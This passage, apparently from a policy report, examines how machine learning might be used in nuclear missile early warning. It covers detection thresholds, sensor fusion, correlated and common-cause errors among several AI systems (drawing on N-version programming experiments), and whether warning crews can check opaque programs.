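Even programs trained on real images can do worse on images from another collection. In *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on one collection of infrared images and tested them on others. One detector, the dense nested attention network, had beaten older filters in the tests by Li, Xiao and colleagues. It found between 72 and 95 percent of the targets, depending on which collections were used for training and testing. On the collection where it did worst, it found 72 or 73 percent,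 while two older filters that need no training found 76 and 78 percent. Those filters also marked several times as many background pixels by mistake. The network might well have found more targets than the filters at an equal number of false pixels, but at the settings in the test it made fewer false detections and missed more targets, a trade-off that the third premise says will not happen.

### Learning the clutter instead

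Supporters reasonably argue that a program can learn to recognise clutter without examples of an attack. The Space Force reports that warning crews track 6,500 events a month, which would give nearly 80,000 examples a year, most of them apparently harmless. Falcone considered identifying false sensor detections one of the more natural near-term uses of deep learning in nuclear command.

If the program passes a track to the crew only when it looks like a known missile, the crew will not see an unfamiliar missile. A program that instead sets aside only tracks that look like known clutter will show the crew an unfamiliar missile, such as the new North Korean one.

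The program can move doubtful tracks down the crew's list instead of deleting them, and score them again each time the satellite observes them. A missile's engines burn for several minutes, and its track should look less and less like a cloud as it climbs. A crew member or a radar operator could also move a track back up the list. This is much safer than automatic rejection, and it fits how Northrop's director described the company's program.

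The likelihood ratio compares how probable a reading is if it comes from a missile with how probable it is if it comes from clutter. A program trained only on clutter can estimate only the second probability, so in effect it treats all readings as equally probable from a missile. This is harmless when missiles and clutter look very different, but it makes the program worse at telling them apart when they look alike.

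Suppose the program sets aside every track that scores between −1.28 and 1.28, which includes the 80 percent of clutter closest to the average. The results depend on how far the missile's typical score is from the clutter's.

| Average score of the missile's tracks | Share that the program sets aside as clutter |
|---|---|
| 4 (familiar missile) | 0.3 percent |
| 2 (dimmer missile) | 24 percent |
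| 1 (very faint missile) | 60 percent |

The program would perform equally well on clutter in all three cases. Without examples of the faint missile, developers cannot tell which row applies to it. The published test of Northrop's program reported no misses, but that result covers only launches the system had already tracked, so it cannot settle the question. A small engine, cloud over the launch site, or a launch in front of a bright glint or a large fire could put a real missile in the lower rows.

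Lowering a track's priority is still dangerous, because a crew has only about three minutes to assess a launch. If the crew reaches the track after ten minutes, the program might as well have deleted it. Radars could still detect an intercontinental missile later, but on Blair's schedule that might leave only two minutes before the president's order. For the United States, the error could use up most of the time available for a decision.

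A program is also less likely to miss every missile in a large attack than in a small one. If it misses 37 percent of the tracks of a new missile, and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses all of five missiles is 0.7 percent. With hundreds of missiles the chance is practically zero, although the program might still underestimate the attack. The true chance would be higher because missiles of one type launched through the same weather tend to produce similar signals, so the misses would not be independent. Even so, the third premise is more credible for a large attack than for one or two missiles of an unfamiliar type. The smaller attack is more likely to come from a new nuclear state, or to be designed to blind the warning system before a larger one.

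### Which error a state fears more

No setting of the program avoids both errors, so somebody has to decide how much each one matters. Decision theory gives a simple rule. The system should report a launch when the likelihood ratio exceeds

(probability of a harmless event ÷ probability of an attack) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed attack).

If a government considers a missed attack ten times worse than it did before, the required ratio falls to a tenth of what it was. In the worked example with one score, the threshold would drop from 3 to about 2.4. The share of missed launches would fall from 16 to about 6 percent, and the false alarm rate would rise from 0.13 to about 0.8 percent.

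How much a country loses by missing an attack depends on which of its weapons would survive. A country whose submarines could retaliate even if its silos were destroyed risks less by waiting than one that might lose most of its weapons in the first strike. Acton (2018) wrote that China and Russia increasingly worried about being unable to deter even a non-nuclear American first strike, partly because American missile defences might intercept their surviving weapons. He thought Washington was unlikely, for the time being, to fear that either country could disarm it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* likewise argues that the effect of AI on stability depends fundamentally on the ability to strike back.

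The best-known evidence for this difference is Saalman's 2018 survey, *Fear of False Negatives*, which reviewed 904 Chinese-language writings on AI and autonomy in military systems. According to Richter and Tom, she found that the Chinese writers worried mainly about false negatives, or missed attacks, while American military analysts did not share that emphasis. In an interview with Gady (2018), *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China’s Nuclear Strategy*, she explained that the fear is of being unable to foresee an attack and respond quickly enough. She added that Chinese planners also recognise the danger of a false positive, which someone might cause by feeding false information into their systems.

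The survey is weaker evidence about missile warning than the number 904 suggests. Saalman called it preliminary. The writings came from universities and institutes of many kinds, including an academy of armoured forces engineering and a fibre optics laboratory, so many of them probably had little to do with nuclear warning. Engineers' publications are also only indirect evidence of how a government would set a threshold.

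Later writings give a more mixed picture. Richter and Tom note that a Chinese military textbook of 2020 stresses rapid response and hardly mentions false alarms. But they also cite studies from 2019 and 2020, by researchers linked to the Air Force Early Warning Academy, on what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, cites a Chinese academic who argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement. She also cites a former head of a Chinese research centre on cyberspace governance, who warned that opaque AI in nuclear control systems could lead people to doubt its decisions in an emergency.

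## Combining many sensors

With one sensor, raising the threshold to cut false alarms means missing more attacks. The fourth premise is that combining data from several sensors, called sensor fusion, gives better results than a classifier can get from one. CNA notes that in the late 1950s the first computer network began to combine data from hundreds of radars to defend North America against Soviet bombers. According to SIPRI, nuclear forces already use hand-written rules to fuse sensor data, so supporters of machine learning have to show both that learned programs do it better and that fusion itself helps as much as they expect.

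### Raw data, features and verdicts

Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*, distinguish three levels at which a system can combine its sensors. It can merge their raw data, features calculated from that data (such as speed), or decisions made separately from each sensor's data.

Two infrared satellites watching the same missile field could detect a plume that each would miss alone, if software added their raw pictures together. Suppose the plume is three times as strong as the noise in each picture, and the detection threshold is four times the noise. Neither satellite reports the missile. Adding the pictures doubles the signal but increases independent noise by a factor of only about 1.4, so the plume reaches 4.2 times the noise and crosses the threshold. The software first has to line the pictures up, which is difficult because satellites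 at different angles see a plume 20 kilometres up against different patches of ground. It also needs the complete pictures, which the DSP satellites never sent to the ground. *Data fusion techniques for fault diagnosis of industrial machines* (2022), a survey, lists the same requirement for factory sensors, which must send all their raw data to one central computer.

A satellite measures brightness and a radar measures echoes, so adding their raw data together makes little sense. Systems normally combine unlike sensors through features or verdicts, according to *Vision and Inertial Sensing Fusion for Human Action Recognition* (2020), a review of programs that recognise people's movements. In missile warning, the satellite could supply the plume's heading, how long the engines burned and the missile's speed when they stopped. The radar could supply an object's size, speed and position some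 minutes later. A program with these features can check whether the object is where the satellite's missile should be by then. But each sensor's software has already discarded whatever did not go into the features, and according to the factory survey, this generally makes combining features less accurate than merging raw data.

At the third level, each sensor's software or crew answers yes or no, and a rule combines the answers. Dual phenomenology, which requires satellites and radars to confirm an attack separately, works this way. Kallas (2025) explains in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* that sensors often send such short summaries because they lack the power or bandwidth to send more. Abdelkader and colleagues describe a compromise in which each sensor reports its result on a scale of several steps. American warning crews similarly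 report no, medium or high confidence in an attack.

### Both sensors or either one

Suppose a satellite and a radar each detect 99 percent of launches and each raise a false alarm on 0.1 percent of harmless events, and their errors are independent. If the system requires both to report a launch, it detects 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 percent, of launches. It raises a false alarm only when both sensors err on the same harmless event, which happens once in a million such events. If the system accepts a report from either sensor, it misses a launch only when both miss it, so it detects 99.99 percent of launches. But an error by either sensor then causes a false alarm, so the false alarm rate rises to about 0.2 percent.

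| Rule | Launches detected | Harmless events reported as launches |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 99 percent | 1,000 in a million |
| Both of two sensors | 98 percent | 1 in a million |
| Either of two sensors | 99.99 percent | about 2,000 in a million |
| Any two of three sensors | 99.97 percent | 3 in a million |

With two sensors, there is still a trade-off between false alarms and missed launches, but it is much better than with one. Requiring both sensors to detect a launch before raising an alarm cuts false alarms a thousandfold and doubles missed launches. With a third independent sensor, requiring any two of the three to detect a launch produces fewer false alarms and fewer missed launches than a single sensor. This is the strongest argument for adding sensors, but a third independent sensor is hard to find because missile warning relies mainly on heat and radio echoes. The third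 sensor would usually be another satellite or radar, with many of the same weaknesses.

When the two sensors disagree, the Chair–Varshney rule weighs each verdict by how much more often the sensor gives it for a launch than for a harmless event. In this example, a yes is 990 times as likely for a launch, and a no is about 100 times as likely for a harmless event. A split verdict is therefore about ten times as likely for a launch. If there are 1,200 harmless events for every launch, the ratio that the Space Force reported for its tracks, the chance that a split verdict means a real launch is less than 1 percent. Two yeses raise that chance to 99.9 percent. In a war where launches were as common as harmless events, a split verdict would mean a 91 percent chance of a real launch. This favours requiring a yes from both sensors in peacetime and accepting a yes from either in wartime.

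Abdelkader and colleagues point out that the rule is optimal only for yes-or-no verdicts, and a system that keeps the underlying measurements can do better. In the earlier worked example, where each measurement averages 0 for clutter and 4 for launches, adding the two measurements gave a false alarm rate of 0.04 percent, compared with 0.6 percent when each had to pass its own threshold. Accepting a pass on either measurement would give about 0.7 percent.

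### When the sensors' errors overlap

All of these figures assume independent errors, but two infrared satellites looking at the same sunlit cloud will often both read too high. Suppose the two measurements in the worked example have a correlation of 0.5 for both clutter and launches. Then when one reads a point above its average, the other reads, on average, half a point above its own.

The sum still averages 8 for launches and 0 for clutter, but it varies more. For independent measurements, the variance of the sum is 1 + 1 = 2. The correlation adds twice 0.5, which raises the variance to 3 and the standard deviation from 1.41 to 1.73. To catch 99 percent of launches, engineers have to set the threshold 2.33 standard deviations below 8, at about 3.97. That is 2.29 standard deviations above the clutter's average, and 1.1 percent of clutter exceeds it. One measurement alone had a false alarm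 rate of 4.7 percent, so adding the second removes about three quarters of the false alarms, compared with 99 percent if the two were independent.

| Correlation between the two measurements | False alarm rate when the sum catches 99 percent of launches |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 percent |
| 0.2 | 0.2 percent |
| 0.5 | 1.1 percent |
| 0.8 | 2.9 percent |
| 1 | 4.7 percent, as with one measurement |

Adding more sensors of the same kind helps less and less, because averaging cancels the errors that differ between sensors but leaves the error they share. If every pair of measurements has a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of them are no better than two independent ones. A correlation of only 0.2 raises the false alarm rate to about five times what it would be with independent errors. In the extreme case, called a common-cause failure, one fault makes all the sensors wrong together.

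*Distributed Binary Detection over Fading Channels* (2015) reports the same effect in networks whose sensors exchange information before they report. The advantage of the exchange shrank as the correlation in the sensors' noise rose from 0.1 to 0.8. Engineers can recover part of the loss by accounting for the correlation in their designs. Most of the classic work on combining decisions assumed independent observations, according to *Fusion of Correlated Decisions Using Regular Vine Copulas* (2018), but researchers have since worked out rules for correlated ones. In a test with three sensors, *Fusing Censored Dependent Data for Distributed Detection* (2015) found that rules modelling the dependence between sensors outperformed one that ignored it.

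Such rules need a good estimate of the correlation between sensors. Warning centres constantly record harmless events, so they could estimate it for clutter from their logs. For a large attack, the estimate would have to come from simulation. A learned program has the same problem, because it learns whatever correlations its training examples contain.

### What fusion adds

Richter and Tom say that fusion reduces the effect of noise or error in any one sensor, keeps the system working if a sensor fails, and speeds up detection and response. The first benefit has the best support. Besides finding plumes too dim for one satellite, a fused system can use one sensor where another is weak. The US Air Force Research Laboratory makes this case in *Fusion-based Target Recognition Systems* for software that identifies mobile targets and shorter-range ballistic missiles. It also argues that fusing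 existing sensors is quicker than waiting for a new generation. It says fusion greatly outperforms single sensors, though it is describing its own project.

The second benefit has limits. In the worked example with independent measurements, losing one of the two raises the false alarm rate about a hundredfold, from 0.04 to 4.7 percent, if the system must still catch 99 percent of launches. The system must also recognise the loss because, as Abdelkader and colleagues note, it has to adjust its threshold to the number of reports that remain. A program that replaced the missing score with zero and kept its old threshold of 4.7 would catch only 24 percent of launches.

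Fusion can also introduce a new weak point. According to Abdelkader and colleagues, a central computer that receives every sensor's data generally detects best, but the whole network depends on it. They describe an alternative in which local centres combine data from nearby sensors first and pass on the results, which spreads the load but lets local errors travel upwards. In a nuclear example from CNA, one program might attach too much importance to routine changes in how an adversary moves its nuclear forces, and pass its finding to a second program that summarises warning information for leaders. The summary would then repeat the first program's mistake. Extra sensors cannot correct an error that enters after their data have been combined, as happened with the faulty chip in June 1980.

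Governments also hope that fusion will save time. CNA lists faster fusion among the likely American aims for AI in nuclear operations, to lengthen the warning before an attack. It expects Russia to want faster processing of data from land, air, undersea and space-based sensors, to gain more time to decide. But on Blair's schedule, radar provides no data on a Russian missile until at least minute ten. Before then, a program could combine data from several satellites faster than crews can, but its assessment would be based only on heat. Most of the minutes it could save are ones in which crews following dual phenomenology are waiting for a different kind of evidence.

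### Chinese research and the fused verdict

Richter and Tom argued in April 2026 that China may be about to make this exchange. According to the Pentagon's 2025 report on China's military, the country has large warning radars and infrared satellites to detect incoming missiles early enough to retaliate before they explode. These are the two kinds of sensor that dual phenomenology needs, but Richter and Tom think China likely lacks that safeguard.

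Richter and Tom argue that a command centre must be able to tell which sensor produced each piece of data so that it can check one kind of sensor against another. They cite Chinese researchers who have instead worked on merging the data. Some, from the missile test complex at Korla in Xinjiang, tried to make missile detection faster and more automatic by fusing data from several sensors. Others, linked to the military, used AI to combine several sensors' measurements of a missile's characteristics into one output. Richter and Tom think such an output can make it harder to trace a detection to the type of sensor behind it. Under time pressure, operators may then accept a high-confidence fused result instead of waiting for two physically different systems to agree.

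The worked example shows how this could happen. Suppose that in one case the satellite's score is 6 and the radar's is 0, and in another both scores are 3. The sum is 6 in both cases, well above the threshold of 4.7. The two cases are equally strong evidence of a launch if the measurements are independent and the program's description of clutter is right. In that description, clutter gives a satellite score of 6 about once in a billion events. But a mirror-like reflection such as the one that misled the Soviet satellite in 1983 might give that score every time the Sun and the clouds lined up. An officer who saw the separate scores would notice that the radar had found nothing unusual in the first case. The radar check protects against mistakes in the description of clutter, and combining the scores removes that protection unless the separate scores stay visible.

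They report that a Rocket Force research director won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. They also find that Chinese analysts hope AI will distinguish real alarms from false ones without slowing the response, so technology might replace the second check. But they also cite an article in the military's newspaper that used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to warn against automated retaliation.

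The evidence about China's actual procedures is weaker than the argument about fused verdicts. Richter and Tom acknowledge that fusion research does not prove that China lacks dual phenomenology, and that secrecy prevents a confident judgement. They would expect a state with the safeguard to use fused results only as advice, to assess each sensor type separately, or to discuss false alarms at a high political level. Few of these signs appear in Chinese military journals, but engineers who write about recognising missiles have little reason to describe launch procedures. American laboratories also publish work on fusion, which by the same test might suggest that the United States lacks dual phenomenology too. Some of the Chinese studies may not be about warning at all, since "target recognition" can also mean distinguishing warheads from decoys for missile defence.

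### A separate assessment for each sensor type

One of Richter and Tom's signs could also serve as a remedy. A warning centre could run one program on satellite data and another on radar data, and show officers both results before combining them. Kallas gives another reason to keep the reports separate. He studies networks in which an enemy controls some of the sensors. One of his defences rates each sensor's reliability from its reports over time and excludes those it identifies as corrupted. This requires the centre to receive each sensor's own report.

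Requiring each assessment to pass its own test makes the system less sensitive. In the worked example with independent measurements, two separate tests with the same combined false alarm rate as the fused score catch about 95 percent of launches instead of 99, so they miss about five times as many. If China's planners still worry most about missed attacks, they have a reason to prefer the fused score.

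The system could avoid most of this problem by applying the usual threshold to the sum and also requiring each sensor to score at least 1. Only 0.3 percent of launches score below 1 on at least one sensor, so the detection rate would drop by at most 0.3 percentage points. But 84 percent of ordinary clutter scores below 1, so when a harmless event produces an extreme reading on one sensor, the other would block the alarm about five times out of six. The satellite score of 6 with a radar score of 0 would not raise an alarm, but the two scores of 3 would. The rule would not stop a false alarm when both sensors give high scores, and it would reject a real missile that one of them could not detect at all.

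The delay comes mostly from waiting for the radars, since running a second program on data the centre already has should take little time. A centre could show the satellite assessment at once, label it as unconfirmed, and update it when radar data arrive. The label would help only if leaders were willing to wait. For missiles fired from submarines close to the coast, or for weapons that fly too low for the radars to detect, the update might come too late or not at all.

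### Provenance and confidence scores

DIU's 2026 request for AI software required data provenance and confidence scores, which would partly address this criticism. An officer could see that an alert rested on two satellites and no radar. But the request does not require two types of sensor to confirm an attack, or the software to assess each type separately. A provenance record could list a satellite and a radar as sources for a fused score of 6 without showing that the radar's own score was 0.

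The confidence score could also mislead. Forecast International's *The AI Challenge* (2025), a commentary on the planned American missile defence system Golden Dome, says that a program that identifies missiles needs back-ups and a way to rate its own confidence, such as a simple percentage. Suppose two sensors each give a score of 3 and harmless events outnumber launches 1,200 to one. A program that assumes the sensors' errors are independent calculates a 71 percent chance that the launch is real. If the errors actually have a correlation of 0.5, the correct figure is 15 percent. The inputs and their sources are the same in both cases, so the provenance record would not reveal the mistake. Evaluators could find it by checking whether about 71 percent of the past events that the program rated at 71 percent were real launches. DIU asks for the documentation of training and test data that this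 check would need, but Abdelkader and colleagues still list calibrating uncertainty in fusion systems as an open research problem.

Speed could undo some of these safeguards. DIU's goal is to display new data within two seconds, and its limit is five. The product must supply pictures for operators and direct data feeds for automated command systems, and its alerts must be able to support both human analysts and automated workflows. An operator may notice that no radar appears in the provenance record and ask why, but an automated system will check for one only if its designers programmed it to.

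## Errors that several systems make together

A second system can catch a mistake only if it does not make the same one. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a Nuclear Threat Initiative report that draws on interviews with 32 experts, suggests a "multi-model rule" for early warning that relies on this. Several distinct models would vote, so that an error or bias in one does not produce a false warning.

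Critics expect learned systems to fail together. The systems may be trained on the same records or simulated attacks, come from one supplier, receive the same faulty update, or start from the same pretrained model, a general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. They may also rely on the same faulty report from an earlier stage. In any of these cases, they could all give the same wrong answer.

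### How a shared cause defeats a second system

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail. In a lecture, Zio (2025) distinguishes this from cascading failure, in which one part fails and the extra load makes others fail. His examples of common causes include extreme conditions, broken shared hardware and human error. The NRC, which regulates American nuclear power plants, groups parts with a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment because they are more likely to fail from the same cause.

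The simplest way to estimate the effect is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each system's errors comes from a cause common to both systems and that the rest are independent. If each system raises a false alarm on a fraction q of harmless events, both raise one on the same event at a rate of

βq + ((1 − β)q)².

The first term accounts for false alarms with a common cause, and the second for those that coincide by chance. The table uses a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent for each system, as in the earlier example of a satellite and a radar.

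| Share of errors from a common cause | Harmless events on which both systems raise a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million |
| 0.1 percent | 2 in a million |
| 1 percent | 11 in a million |
| 10 percent | 101 in a million |

If only 0.1 percent of each system's false alarms come from a common cause, the rate of joint false alarms doubles, because independent systems rarely err on the same event. If the share is 10 percent, nearly all joint false alarms come from the common cause.

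Adding a third system does not help in this model. PTC's software manual page *Beta Factor Model* explains that the model assumes a common cause makes every part in the group fail. Even if all three systems had to agree, they would still raise 100 joint false alarms per million events. This assumption is pessimistic, since a real common cause may affect only some of the systems.

In this model, a better classifier could leave the joint rate almost unchanged. Suppose the common share is 1 percent, and new software removes 80 percent of each system's independent false alarms but none of the common ones. Each system's false alarms would fall by 79 percent, but the joint rate would fall only from 11 to 10 in a million. Crews would have much less to review, but leaders would be almost as likely as before to receive a false alert that both systems confirmed. The joint rate would fall much further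 if the software also recognised events that mislead both systems.

### The 1986 experiment and its repetition

Programmers once hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. In N-version programming, a method that dates from 1978, several teams write the same program, and a vote among the finished versions decides the output. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this idea on a task close to missile warning.

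Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program. It had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether an object was a threat and, if so, signal the launch of an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

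Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 tests, and eight failed on two of those. According to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), 127 tests with two or more failures would be expected if the versions failed independently.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and a preliminary analysis found that every shared fault occurred at both universities. One shared fault involved geometry. Three echoes lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. They cautioned that they had tested one small problem, and did not conclude that voting was useless.

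Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent the method, and his former students blamed the result on casual programming and inadequate testing. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that a NASA study with 20 versions had also found that versions did not fail independently. They reported that a single version failed, on average, on about 700 tests in a million, and that three versions voting together failed on about 40. Voting therefore made the programs much more reliable, but their published failure counts imply that three independent versions would have failed on only about one.

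In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. Five kinds of agent wrote 69 versions in three programming languages, and 48 passed the 200-test screen. In a million tests, at least two versions failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Using different suppliers and languages often did not prevent shared failures. Among pairs of programs from different kinds of agent where both had failures, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs.

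Most failures came from one mistake. Many programs needed the smallest circle that contains three points but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single version failed 10,469 times. The worst group failed 419 times, presumably because at least two of its members made this mistake. Voting removed the unusual errors but not the common ones, as in the beta-factor model.

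### How often different models make the same mistake

The agents in the 2026 repetition wrote ordinary programs, not classifiers. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) also tested ordinary programs, which twelve language models wrote to solve 224 programming problems. Letting five solutions vote raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain expected if the solutions had failed independently. When one model had written all five, the figure was 24 percent. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, than on typical inputs.

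*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one collection of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against the 33 percent expected if they picked wrong answers at random. On another collection, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs.

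When models make the same errors, a vote among them can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, on average. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent, and the best single model on 90.5 percent. Weaker models in the vote probably explain part of that gap.

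*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions. The typical range it gives for people, 0.1 to 0.3, comes from an earlier study, so the comparison is rough. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

These figures do not carry over directly to a missile classifier. A program that can answer only "missile" or "harmless" has one way to be wrong about an event, so two programs that are both wrong always agree. The important number is how often both are wrong about the same event. The coding experiments measured this, but the 60 and 87 percent figures do not. Nobody seems to have published it for missile warning classifiers.

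The comparison with language models probably fits better when two classifiers read the same infrared data and learned from the same logs, as two language models learn from much the same text. A classifier for radar echoes and one for infrared signals receive different measurements, so a cloud that misleads one may not affect the other. Both could still make the same error when a real rocket takes off, by mistaking a satellite launch for an attack.

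Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy could also apply to sensors. As classifiers improve, the easy mistakes disappear, and the remaining errors may be mostly on events that are hard for any program, such as an unusually bright glint. The share of errors that programs have in common would then rise even as each program's error rate fell. This conjecture is easy to test on recorded events.

### Which shared causes are documented

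| Shared cause | How it could mislead several systems | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | The programs learn the same wrong labels or lack the same kind of event | Conjecture; Ron and colleagues name shared training text as a possible influence but did not test it separately |
| Simulator | The programs learn the same mistakes about a foreign missile | Conjecture; Camus and colleagues showed that the choice of simulator affects accuracy, but not that it causes joint errors |
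| Supplier | The programs come from the same tools and design habits | Documented for language models: a shared company raised agreement on wrong answers by about 2 to 7 percentage points in Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice data |
| Pretrained model | The adapted programs inherit errors from the original | Documented for language models: two related models in the same study agreed on 97 percent of the questions both got wrong |
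| Software update | Every copy receives the same fault at once | Conjecture for warning software, though the NRC treats shared maintenance as a reason to expect joint failures |
| Faulty upstream report | Several programs repeat one false event, which looks like several confirmations | Documented without AI in November 1979, when simulated attack data appeared at several command posts; hypothetical for AI tools |

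According to a 2025 workshop report from the Federation of American Scientists, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, the United States was probably still exploring how to use machine learning in its nuclear forces. If so, most of these causes are risks for future systems. But the Space Force has since accepted FORGE, the satellite ground software whose maker reports using machine learning throughout. Two satellites that seem to confirm each other may therefore depend on the same software, and a fault in it could affect both, whether it uses machine learning or hand-written rules.

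### Making the systems differ

Older systems share faults too. In June 1980, a single chip put false missile counts on the screens of several command posts, and the programs that students wrote by hand for the 1986 experiment failed together on 1,255 tests. The AI-written versions failed together on 429, even though there were more of them. Shape of Code warns against concluding that the AI programs were better than human work in general, because later studies with people also found much lower error rates than the 1986 one. The experiments are good evidence against assuming that systems fail independently, but they do not show that learned systems share more errors than hand-built ones.

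Supporters also argue that using different sensors, data and teams would lower the common share. Nogueira and colleagues' results support this for models: mixed groups achieved 44 percent of the possible gain, compared with 24 percent for groups from a single model. In the beta-factor example, reducing the common share from 10 to 1 percent cuts joint false alarms from 101 to 11 in a million, even if neither system becomes more accurate. Halving each system's false alarm rate while the share stays at 10 percent would reduce them only to about 50.

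However, the systems have to differ in what misleads them. Using programmers from two universities did not prevent shared faults in 1986, and using different suppliers and languages did not prevent them in 2026. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers look for ways in which several parts could fail together and change the design to remove them. A warning centre could do the same by listing the events that mislead each sensor and choosing a second sensor that those events do not affect. Radar, for example, is not misled by the sunlit clouds that can mislead infrared sensors. A second program reading the same infrared picture could be misled by the same events, even if another company wrote it.

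Greater diversity also produces more disagreements, which some systems handle more easily than others. Knight and Leveson describe a flap control system on the Airbus A310 that ran two programs and disconnected if their outputs differed too much, leaving the crew to land with backup procedures. On Swedish railways, a disagreement turned the signals red. A missile warning centre has no equally safe way to settle a disputed warning.

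### Testing for shared errors without an attack

A third reply is that engineers can measure joint errors before they rely on a system. They will usually have to, because an exact formula for the correlation is difficult to obtain, according to *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025). Joint false alarms are the easier kind to test for, since warning centres constantly record harmless events. Suppose two programs read the same satellite data, and each has a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent. They judge about 78,000 harmless events a year, roughly the number that the Space Force's crews track. With a common share of 10 percent, they would raise about eight joint false alarms a year, and engineers would soon notice. With a share of 1 percent, they would raise slightly fewer than one a year. If the errors were independent, they would raise one about every 13 years.

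Proving that the programs are nearly independent would take much longer. By the rule of three, engineers would need about three million harmless events without a joint error to show that the joint error rate is below one in a million, which would take 38 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, similarly argue that for software with extremely low failure rates, experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently. Engineers could shorten the test by using the far more numerous raw detections, but the programs' errors might overlap less on those than on the difficult tracks.

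The average also hides rare conditions. If an alignment of Sun, cloud and satellite misled both programs only once in five years, a one-year test would have about an 80 percent chance of missing it. Nogueira and colleagues' results on edge cases suggest that the share of errors the programs have in common, when measured on ordinary events, may be too low for unusual ones.

Engineers can test for some shared faults on purpose instead of waiting for them to occur. Eurasia Review recommends that exercise directors remove the "exercise" label from a report, insert contradictory reports, replay an old briefing, and then check what the system blocks and what reaches a person. The same method could show whether several programs repeat one false report as though each had confirmed it.

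Missed attacks are much harder to test for. If each program misses 1 percent of launches and the misses are independent, both programs would miss the same launch one time in 10,000. If 10 percent of each program's misses come from a shared cause, both would miss about one launch in 900. At about 300 launches a year, that is about one joint miss every three years. Engineers would learn of it only if another source reported the launch. A shared weakness that appears only in a large nuclear attack would not show up in these launches at all.

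Simulation could fill the gap, and Shaw and colleagues expect warning models to need synthetic data. But if developers use the same simulator to train two programs and to test them, the programs can agree with each other and pass the test but still be wrong about a real missile. Knight and Leveson raised a similar objection to a proposal by engineers to skip independent checks and accept an output whenever two versions agreed. They also cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. They explain that people who write tests tend to make the same mistakes as people who write programs.

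Kim and colleagues found that a language model grading others overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A warning centre that used one classifier to label the test data for another could get inflated scores in the same way.

A separate team with its own simulator would test the system better, since it would be less likely to repeat the developers' mistakes. But if both teams relied on the same intelligence about a foreign missile, any error in it would appear in both the training data and the test.

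## Unexplained errors and human checks

When two programs make the same error, the crew that reads their results is the last check before an alert goes up the chain of command. Tamburrini and other critics doubt that crews can do this job if a program is opaque, meaning that they cannot follow how it reached its answer. Whether this doubt is justified depends on how much crews could learn from older software and whether that knowledge has ever helped them catch a false alarm.

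### What an operator can trace

When a fixed threshold triggers an alarm, an operator can trace it to one measured value. In the earlier example, where clutter scores average 0 and launch scores average 4, a reading of 2.1 triggers an alarm because it exceeds the limit of 1.67. The operator can then ask what besides a launch might have produced that reading, such as a glint or a badly adjusted sensor.

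A program that adds up 32 weak measurements gives the operator much less information. Suppose each measurement averages 0 for clutter and 1 for launches. To catch 99 percent of launches, the program has to report every track whose total exceeds about 18.8. An operator who sees only a total of 20 can't tell whether the track has 32 unremarkable readings of about 0.6 each or one reading of 15 and almost nothing on the rest, which would suggest a faulty sensor.

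This program could print its 32 contributions because it only adds them. When measurements matter only in combination, no single list of contributions is correct. For example, a program that multiplies two readings of 3 gives a score of 9. If either reading were 0, the score would be 0, so each reading seems to account for all nine points. Some explanation methods would credit each with 4.5, but that split is a convention. A neural network contains many such interactions, so an explanation of its output is a simplified model of the network and can itself be wrong.

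### Two minutes at the console

Falcone and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fictional sergeant at Buckley Space Force Base in 2028, who has less than two minutes to evaluate a warning and report it. He used to check each alarm against his sensor's settings and raw output. For an infrared alarm, he might check whether the bright spot had moved over the last few images and whether anyone had just changed the sensor's sensitivity. If the spot had stayed still for a minute, he would have good reason to suspect a fire or a cloud.

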